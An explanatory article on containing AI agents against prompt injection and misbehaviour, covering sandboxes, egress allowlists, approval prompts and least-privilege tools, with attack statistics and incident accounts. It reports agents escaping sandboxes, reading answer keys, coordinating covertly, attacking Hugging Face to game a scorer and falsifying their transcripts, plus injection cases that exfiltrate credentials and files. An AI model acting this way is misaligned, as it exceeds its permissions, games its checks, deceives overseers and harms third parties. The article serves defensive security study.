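# Containing AI agents inside an organisation, and why the same defences fall short on open networks

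## Agents, prompt injection and the managed perimeter

Containment is the practice of restricting what an AI agent can reach, so that a mistake or an attack does limited damage. An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, planning a step, calling a tool, reading the result and planning again. A tool is any function that lets the model read or change something outside itself, such as a company database, a web browser or an email account. Organisations use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and these jobs require access that a chatbot does not need.

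In *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that it routinely gives agents enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Its engineers split the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but every new permission increases the possible damage, which containment is meant to cap.

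### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, reduces the loop to three steps: plan, act and observe. The model plans, and the software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into text for the model. Further software, called the scaffold, supplies the particular tools and extras such as a memory.

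In a single turn, the model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request, then writes the name of a tool and the parameters for it. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context, the running text from which the model generates its next step.

Agents are flexible because they choose each step based partly on what their tools return. An agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, and one whose code fails a test can read the error and try again. But whoever wrote the text that a tool returns also has some influence over what the agent does next.

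### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker puts text where an agent will read it to get the agent to follow the attacker's instructions. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden line asking for the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the line and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a victim.

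The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address. Many people now confuse it with jailbreaking, as Willison complained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). In a jailbreak, the user persuades a model to break its developer's rules, which embarrasses the developer. When a prompt injection arrives through an email or a web page, the victim is usually the user.

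Ordinary programs can receive commands and data through separate interfaces, but language models have no such division. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers, that an agent holds the system prompt, the user's request and every tool result in one context. Developers put separators between the parts, but the model still processes the whole as one sequence, so text from a web page can imitate text from the user. Wang and colleagues describe a competition for attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier text as it produces the next word. A successful injection draws weight away from the system prompt.

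Telling the model to ignore any instructions it finds in data helps somewhat, but an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. A harder problem is that plenty of legitimate work depends on acting on what one reads. An agent may have to follow a configuration file, or do one thing if a document contains a certain entry and another if it does not. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences with such tasks in mind and found none that was at once trustworthy, useful and fast. They argue that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress the context that realistic tasks need. It is often impossible to tell from a sentence alone whether it is information or an attack, because that depends on what the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, wanted the agent to do with the document.

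### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's engineers group the risks of AI agents by whether they come from the user, the model or an outsider. A user may misuse the agent, maliciously or carelessly, for instance by telling it to skip an annoying check or run a destructive command that the user does not understand. The model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. An outsider may use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software that runs the agent.

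Models can still misbehave as they improve. Weaker models misread situations and make obvious errors, while stronger ones make fewer errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic has seen Claude models, with no attacker involved, escape a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key.

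One incident can also fall into more than one category. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into running a ready-made prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came through a trusted user, a defence that checks whether an action matches the user's wishes would not have flagged it. The engineers remark that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. Limiting where data may go would have stopped the theft, as would keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach. Neither measure depends on knowing whether the user, the model or an outsider is at fault.

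### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has three things, which Willison named the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read the attacker's instructions, fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, but it is hard to find every way an agent can send information out. It can do so by making a request to a web service, loading an image or offering the user a link to click.

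Willison mainly warned people who combine tools from different makers, because tools that are safe separately can together provide all three parts of the trifecta. A single tool can also provide all three. A connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public issues, which an attacker can file, open private repositories, and create proposed changes that carried private data out.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that can't send data out can still delete files or approve a false invoice on an attacker's instructions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a review of a paper by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Willison (2025) gives a broader rule, which is to assume that once an attacker's text has entered the context, the attacker controls everything the model produces next, including tool calls. Most attacks achieve less than this,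 but the assumption is useful in design because it directs attention to the worst the agent could do.

A company's purchasing agent might read messages from suppliers, consult internal budgets and send offers. Its job would then give it all three parts of the trifecta, and a supplier who got it to reveal the budget for an order would know how high a price to quote.

### How far the model's own resistance goes

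Developers train models to resist injections, with much better results than before. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in November 2025 that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The success rate rose to 63% with 100 attempts. In May 2026, Anthropic reported a success rate of about 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark.

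However, repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, this is about 9.5%, the same order of magnitude as the reported 5–6%. For a thousand attempts, it is 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since a text that fails against one copy of a model will often fail against the next, but an attacker with a mailing list can make a great many of them.

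The rates also depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's September 2026 figures for Claude Fable 5.1 span almost three orders of magnitude:

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attack success without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, one attempt | 0.1% | – |
| Known attacks, up to 15 attempts | 1.0% | – |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
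| Operating a computer by its screen, adaptive attacker | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
| Browsing, attacks developed against an older model | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |

The safeguards are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the browsing test, a second classifier also blocked dangerous actions. The known attacks come from a different Gray Swan benchmark than the one in the May account, so the two 0.1% figures are not directly comparable.

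The coding tests used Shade, an automated attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked, with 200 attempts at each. Its stronger version succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40, and in 36 with the probes switched on. Anthropic treats this as a stress test, not a forecast, which seems fair because a real attacker can seldom rehearse against the exact target, and repeated attempts risk detection.

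When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like hacking, a safety classifier can hand it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But about 64% of the requests in the test went to Opus 4.8, and users of the product would have the same fallback. Claude Opus 5 did worse against this attacker, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, including some against Opus 5 itself.

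Browsing gives the most reason for optimism. In May 2026, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of browser attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. A few months later, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, the result that prompted The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Fable 5.1 also had no failures in 110 scenarios with safeguards on. But zero failures in 110 scenarios is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% in similar scenarios, and attackers who adapt their attacks to the current model may succeed more often than these figures suggest.

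Prompt-injection scores are provisional. For example, Opus 5's failure rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's known attacks was 2.0% in The Decoder's report and 4.8% in Anthropic's September figures, which covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. A model that resists prompt injection may also still comply with malicious requests from its own users. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 22 September, but in tests without production safeguards it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

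In the paper that Willison reviewed in June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought it unlikely that general-purpose agents could offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. In December 2025, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The measured success rates of attacks have fallen since, but a low rate on one set of attacks puts no upper limit on how successful a new attack could be. Anthropic's engineers therefore hold that the model cannot be the only defence. Training and classifiers only influence how an agent tends to behave, so a boundary in its environment is needed to limit what it can do.

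### Three settings

Someone must have the authority to set these boundaries. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

A managed perimeter is a set of agents, tools and data over which one organisation can set and enforce rules. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement singular governance. When a company's purchasing agent asks another of its agents for a budget figure, the company controls both agents' permissions and can stop either one. Trust is based on provenance, since the company knows where both agents came from.

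In a federated arrangement, several known organisations agree on common rules for their agents in a shared setting, such as a marketplace whose operator sets the terms. Each organisation still governs its own agents but cannot inspect or correct the others' agents at will, and the members' interests may diverge. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can both obey the marketplace's rules while one seeks a lower price and the other a higher one.

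On an open network, agents meet unknown counterparties (agents, people or services that act for a different principal), and no one can set rules for all of them. Participants may voluntarily adopt common standards. Where they don't, Reid and colleagues treat distrust as the default, with each side containing and verifying every interaction.

In their industry consultations, a snapshot of mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations were mainly using internal productivity agents and narrow customer-facing ones under strict controls. They argue that an organisation enters a new setting by deciding to deploy agents there, however capable those agents are. In practice the boundary between settings is less clear, because consumers have started using their own agents to access companies' services. Outside text gets in even more easily. A supplier's email reaches the purchasing agent even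 if the company owns every agent in the system. The company can limit what its agent does with the email, but it can't control what the supplier writes.

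## Isolating where the agent runs

Isolation limits an agent from outside the model, through the operating system, the hardware or the network, so the limits hold whatever the model outputs. We can judge each layer with Willison's worst-case rule, by assuming that an attacker already controls everything the model writes and checking what the attacker still can't reach. No single layer covers files, secrets and network connections equally well, so products combine several.

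### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

A process sandbox restricts a single program. When a command from the agent tries to open a file or a network connection, the operating system checks the attempt against a set of permissions and blocks anything they don't allow. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs this way. It can write only to directories that the user has approved, and it has no outgoing network connection by default, as Willison noted in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). A compromised model can still write any command, but commands that try to change a file outside those directories or contact an outside server will fail.

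This check works the same way however the command is worded. Some products instead keep a list of commands that the agent may run without asking, and an attacker can hide a dangerous action inside a command that looks harmless. In March 2026 Willison described how Snowflake's Cortex agent ran malware because the attacker had wrapped it in a command from the safe list. Willison prefers to assume that a command can do anything the operating system lets its process do, and to set the limits in the operating system.

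A container gives a program its own view of files and running processes. Ordinary containers share one kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs code in gVisor, a container system that puts a second kernel between the program and the real one. The containers run on Anthropic's servers, and their files are deleted at the end of each session. An attacker who took over the code running there could not access files on the user's computer or leave anything in the container for the next session.

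A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own kernel, files and processes. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the host, the real computer it runs on. An attacker who becomes administrator inside the virtual machine still controls only that machine, and needs a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the host. Anthropic uses a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms are outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would keep working even if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

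Some models can now find a way out of a virtual machine. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a result that the security company Trail of Bits published in August. A researcher there expected OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine, and it did so often enough to convince the researcher that such machines can't contain a model skilled at hacking. Containment is difficult because a virtual machine exposes so much software to the program inside it. Even support for a display gives an attacker more code to attack. In May, Anthropic reported that it had found its hypervisors dependable, but it was describing failures in everyday products, where few agents are trying hard to get out.

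James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed a much stronger design, called Guillotine, for powerful models that might act against their operators (Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). It is a purpose-built hypervisor with hardware enforcement, fail-safes and an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. An air gap would prevent most of the thefts in this section, but it would also prevent an agent from answering email or placing an order, so it suits tests of dangerous models better than office work.

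A weakness in a sandbox does harm only when an agent uses it. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, Anthropic researchers O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested how often Claude does this by giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help to finish the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models. The scenarios are meant to be tempting, so the rates in normal work should be lower. Simple measures, such as telling the model the sandbox's rules and giving it a way to report weaknesses, cut the rate by up to 96%. From a starting rate of one third, that would still leave just over one escape in a hundred cases. But these measures change only what the model tends to do, and an attacker who controls the model can ignore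 them.

### Shared files and credentials

An agent needs access to the user's files to do useful work on them, so designers make exceptions to the isolation. In Cowork, the user picks a workspace folder and the software mounts it, making it visible inside the virtual machine. The user's other files stay hidden even if an attacker fully controls the agent. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion, and a company's administrators can restrict which folders employees may share. An attacker who controls the agent can still damage files in a writable folder.

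A folder the agent is allowed to use can contain a link to a file somewhere else, so the software has to follow the link before checking whether the agent may open the file. If it checks first, the link can lead the agent out of the permitted folder.

Files can also carry an attack from the sandbox to the host. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes July 2026 research by the security company Pillar Security in which an agent did this without leaving its sandbox. The agent wrote a file in the workspace, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on the file and ran a command. The sandbox had restricted the agent correctly but did not restrict that program.

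Anthropic had a related problem with Claude Code, which runs on the user's machine. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to it. In the simplest, a developer opened someone else's project to review it, and Claude Code read the project's settings before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. An attacker could put a command in those settings, and it would run before the developer answered. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user has answered. Anthropic's engineers advise treating a newly opened project like any request from the internet, even though its files are already on the user's disk.

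Passwords and access keys can stay out of the sandbox. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a token with narrower rights, which lasts for one session and can be revoked separately by Anthropic. Because the credentials never enter the virtual machine, a compromised agent there can't leak them. Deno Sandbox, a hosted service for running untrusted code, extends this to keys for outside services. As Willison explained in February 2026, code in the sandbox gets only a placeholder. When a request leaves for the approved service, a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) replaces the placeholder with the real key.

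An attacker who can't steal the key may still be able to use it, because the proxy attaches it to harmful requests as well as useful ones. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) discusses a gym's agent whose makers limited which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. Isolation controls only whether an agent can reach a service, so limiting what it does there requires permissions on individual tools.

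### Egress control

Egress control limits where data may go from inside the perimeter, usually by blocking every outgoing connection except those to destinations on an allowlist. Anthropic's documentation for its open-source sandbox requires both file isolation and network isolation, a rule that wal.sh's *Agent Sandbox Architectures* uses to test other products. Without file isolation, a compromised program can read secret keys and send them out through any connection it has. A program that gets past the file restrictions can contact anyone if the network is open.

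In the phishing exercise of February 2026, Claude leaked an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Blocking connections to unknown destinations would have stopped the theft. The researchers later shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team then added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

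An allowlist can still let data out. Cowork has to call Anthropic's own service to function, so that service was on its allowlist. An outside researcher showed how to exploit this with a file in the user's workspace that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The proxy that enforced the allowlist let the upload through because it checked only the destination, which was approved.

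Anthropic's engineers now think of an allowlist entry as granting every function the agent can reach at an address, where they had previously thought of it as permission to contact that address. By approving their own service, they had also approved uploads to any customer's account on it. Similarly, if a company lets its purchasing agent look up prices on a supplier's website and the site has a contact form, the agent also has a way to send the supplier the company's budget.

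Anthropic fixed the flaw with a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, which passes only requests that carry the session's own token. The proxy had to be inside because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. A company that allows an outside service can't always do the same, since it may be unable to tell from the traffic whether a request uses its own account or an attacker's. It may have to either block the service or accept everything the service can do.

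Web pages have the same weakness. In October 2026 Willison described an attack by the research group Parameter Labs on ChatGPT's previews of web pages. The previews could load scripts from only a handful of domains, but one of these, YouTube, had a function that an attacker could use to return a script of their choosing. Combined with another flaw, this let an attacker use a shared link to steal private data from the person who opened it. OpenAI has since fixed the vulnerability.

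In Cowork, a proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed, while the standard hypervisor and system-call filters held. Anthropic's engineers conclude that, in general, custom components are the ones to worry about, because attackers have spent years testing the standard ones. It still makes sense to review custom code first, but after the Trail of Bits result, those years of testing no longer justify assuming that standard components will hold.

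### Approval prompts and Anthropic's three designs

Claude Code originally relied on its user for containment. It could read files freely but asked permission before each write, shell command or network connection. Users approved about 93% of these prompts. Most requests from a coding agent are presumably fine, so this figure doesn't by itself show that users were careless, and Anthropic gives no figure for how many harmful requests they approved. But the company reports that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks of launch.

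Anthropic then added a process sandbox, where Claude Code can read files and write within the workspace but has no network access by default. The agent mostly works there without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84%. Prompts now appear only when the agent tries to cross a boundary, so users have a better reason to read them.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to supervise the whole task instead of each step. Anthropic's engineers doubt this will last, because users have to notice when an agent goes off course, and that gets harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in groups.

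Most Cowork users are office workers who can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic gave the product a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval. The three designs compare as follows.

| | Server-side container | Operating-system sandbox | Local virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
| Overhead | Starting a container | Low | Booting a full virtual machine |
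| What a compromised agent can damage | Temporary files on Anthropic's servers | The local workspace | The folders the user has mounted |
| What the user has to judge | No commands | Whether a shell command is safe | No commands, but which folders to share |

These limits cover the files and code in each environment, but the agent can also reach any outside services the user connects. The server-side container best protects the user's machine but is the least useful for work on it. The operating-system sandbox is fast and flexible, but a process outside it decides whether to enforce the restrictions for each command. A command can therefore run without restrictions because of a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user who clicks to approve it.

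The first version of Cowork removed that possibility by running the whole agent inside the virtual machine, where no component could grant an exception. This design proved fragile, because the agent couldn't respond if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept code execution inside, which it says had minimal effect on security. It also moved locally installed connectors outside, partly because some of them need to work with programs on the host. Those connectors now run like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine doesn't contain them.

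In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic uses a classifier in place of the user to review each action that still needs approval before it runs. According to the May 2026 account, the classifier stops about 83% of actions that go further than the user intended and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode with Claude Opus 5 that worked about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt. Both Rehberger and Willison concluded that an unattended agent needs a sandbox with a restricted network, even with the classifier. Anthropic also describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

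### What isolation hides from security teams

Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs and files. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software couldn't see what the agent was doing. Claude runs in a virtual machine that isolates it from the host. This isolation also prevents software on the host from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine, so the endpoint detection software sees only a single hypervisor process.

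Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators export event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. Also, if instructions in a malicious document lead an agent to send data through an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it, although this slows the agent down and will miss some attacks.

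Moving agents into virtual machines may reduce the damage an attacker can do but also make the attack harder to notice. A company that does this needs monitoring inside the virtual machines or at the points where data leaves them. OpenAI learned in the summer of 2026 how much harm late detection can cause.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards so the results would reflect what the models could really do. The sandboxes were supposed to separate the agents from the internet, from OpenAI's infrastructure and from one another.

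The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal server running a product called Artifactory. Many agents shared this server, which could connect to the internet to fetch packages when they could not. It was a trusted component on the boundary, and it failed in two ways. Agents found they could leave messages for one another on it using only the permissions needed to install a package. They also found previously unknown flaws in it, which gave them access to the internet.

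OpenAI had more than two months of warning. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the dates from a talk that OpenAI gave in August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent discovers that it can write files to the package server |
| 26 May | Agents first gain indirect internet access through the server |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI deletes their messages and fixes a flaw |
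| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by autonomous agents |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies the attack on its package server and starts revoking credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI learns that its own agents attacked Hugging Face |

OpenAI made the connection only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that an internal team had seen an agent post to the message board in late May and had done nothing about it. Green adds that when OpenAI rebuilt the server in July, it did not fix an operating system flaw that had been known for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research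 clusters.

Part of the attack on Hugging Face ran in sandboxes that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said that the company's isolation was never compromised. A sandbox protects the machine it runs on, but an attacker can still use it to attack other systems if its network is open.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so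 most never took part.

The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task, because the flaw they were supposed to use couldn't be exploited. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They didn't submit them because they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. Much of what the agents did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was meant to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR thinks this was a stronger motive than stealing the answers.

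Agents did things together that they couldn't have done alone. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board during its active periods. Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the rest. OpenAI designed its sandboxes on the assumption that each agent would have only its own time and knowledge, but the message board made that false even before the agents reached the internet.

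The agents also learned to falsify their own transcripts by making them show a different command from the one that had run. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An organisation that relies on an agent's log needs to store that log where the agent can't alter it.

METR's evidence has gaps. Its investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Some of the relevant activity was missing from the data. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR reports that no redaction was important to its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Its remit did not include the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure or OpenAI's response.

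In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails in its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. It plans tighter network limits, regular automated security tests, better alerts and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It also wants prevention, detection and mitigation controls to be independent, so that one failure doesn't disable the rest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses how agents had difficult tasks and no safe way to give up on them, a cause that no sandbox addresses.

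The incident prompted Anthropic to check its own records. In July it reported that among 141,006 evaluation runs, six had affected the systems of real organisations, in three incidents. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner had left the internet available, so Claude could reach real systems without breaking through any boundary. It treated the systems it found as part of the exercise. In one incident it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before automated scanners had it removed about an hour later.

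### Whether sandboxing is enough

Green argues that a sandbox around each agent isn't enough when the agents can pass text to one another. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, yet they left instructions in a shared store of software packages, and those instructions changed what other agents did. Green also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, though Green knew of no case outside a laboratory. Together these are the two parts of a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next: text that takes over an agent, and an agent that delivers the text to another agent.

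Most organisations use email, Slack and shared documents, even if they don't run thousands of agents on one package server. Replacing the package server with these tools, and OpenAI's test agents with personal agents that have different owners, gives "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs", in Green's words. A worm could spread without any agent leaving its sandbox, because each agent's owner set it up to read and write messages. Anthropic's researchers encountered a small version of this problem when they pasted a working attack into a Slack channel that agents could read.

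*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks by where isolation first fails: between the agent and its user, its tools, the actions it executes, other agents, or the wider environment. A sandbox mainly protects the point where the agent's decisions become actions. Jing and colleagues also want agents to treat each message from another agent as a limited contribution that they have to check, which a sandbox cannot enforce.

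The best case against Green is that OpenAI's sandboxes were bad, so we can learn little about good ones from their failure. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quoted in July, thought that an openly available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped and broken into most networks. On this view, the incident is surprising only to someone who assumed that OpenAI had sounder sandboxes. The blogger Martin Alderson makes a similar case using a second group of OpenAI agents that investigators found later. OpenAI had blocked one type of web request, wrongly believing that this would stop the agents from writing to the internet. It had also allowlisted an entire Microsoft cloud storage domain, and the agents got out through it. Alderson acknowledges that OpenAI may have had reasons it hasn't explained.

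Green's own account supports much of this criticism. OpenAI ignored an early warning, left a known flaw unfixed and let agents that were supposed to be isolated share a server. Each failure has a familiar remedy, and the attack on Hugging Face might well not have happened if OpenAI had applied them all. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, which has largely seen the incidents as an alignment crisis.

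But better engineering answers only part of Green's argument. It can close channels that agents were never supposed to have, such as the package server, though even those are hard to list in advance. In late September, after announcing its reforms, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached an outside chatbot through the system that translates web names into addresses. Email is harder to close off because the agent needs it for its work. A sandbox can keep a purchasing agent away from payroll files and stop it from contacting strangers, but messages from approved suppliers will still reach it, along with any instructions they contain.

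## Restricting tools and permissions

A purchasing agent has to place orders, so an attacker who controls the agent can place orders too, without leaving the sandbox. To limit the damage, the company has to decide which orders the agent may place, on whose authority, and when a person must approve them first. The usual guide is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, a program should have only the permissions its current task needs.

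### Least privilege for agents

An administrator can set permissions once for most software because the program does the same job every day, but an agent gets a new job with each request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that an agent needs its email-sending tool when the user wants to send Alice an update. When the user only wants a summary of unread messages, the same tool mainly helps an attacker who has hidden instructions in one of them. A fixed set of permissions is therefore either too loose to stop many attacks or too strict for some of the agent's tasks.

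A company can restrict an agent by leaving tools it doesn't need off the list the model receives, such as a payment tool for an agent that only compares prices. If the agent does need to pay, the company can limit the tool's arguments (the values the model fills in when it calls the tool) to approved suppliers and sums below a set amount. The company can also choose whose credentials the call uses. If the agent has its own powerful account, everyone who can talk to the agent can use that account's permissions through it. Using the requesting employee's credentials instead limits the agent to what that employee is allowed to do.

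Credentials should also expire. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, recommends short-lived credentials that work for one task and one resource. It also warns that stopping an agent may not cancel a token that another service already holds, and that revoking the token does not stop work already under way. Security teams therefore need to be able to stop an agent and revoke its tokens.

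Someone still has to decide about actions outside the limits. In the guide's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would refer the decision to someone else, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover the case, but the agent may conclude that renewal is part of its job.

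OpenAI recommends an approval step that is independent of the agent and shows the reviewer the proposed effect, not just the name of a familiar service. People stop reading prompts that appear too often, so the other limits have to be good enough that approval is rarely needed.

### Rules in the prompt and filters outside the model

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limits in its system prompt. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this with removing forbidden tools before the model sees them. The tests used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call tools. MCP has no built-in way to restrict tools by an agent's role.

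Uppala assembled a registry of 507 tools for services such as Stripe and GitHub, and wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool from the wrong department. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a $5,000 refund. Other tasks only imply the forbidden action, or lead up to it with a harmless request. Each model saw between 71 and 182 tools and had to choose one. The table gives the share of tasks in which it chose an unauthorised tool.

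| Model | All tools visible, no guidance | All tools visible, allowlist in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The figures of 48.5–68.5% come from models that had no instructions about which tools to avoid, so they don't measure disobedience. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a paper on data sharing between organisations, quotes them as results for prompt-only control, and Uppala's own abstract is also unclear about this. When given an explicit list of permitted tools and told to use no others, the models still chose a forbidden tool in 4–37% of tasks. The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't choose a tool it isn't offered.

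The test also forced a tool call every time, so the models couldn't refuse. In a separate test, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that no authorised tool could satisfy. With only the allowlist in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases, but Llama did so in only 13%. The requests differed between the tests, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the 11.5% in the first test probably overstates how often Haiku would break the rule in normal use. An operator who relies on the prompt would have to repeat such tests for every new model. Microsoft reached a similar conclusion after more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded against agents that relied on instructions.

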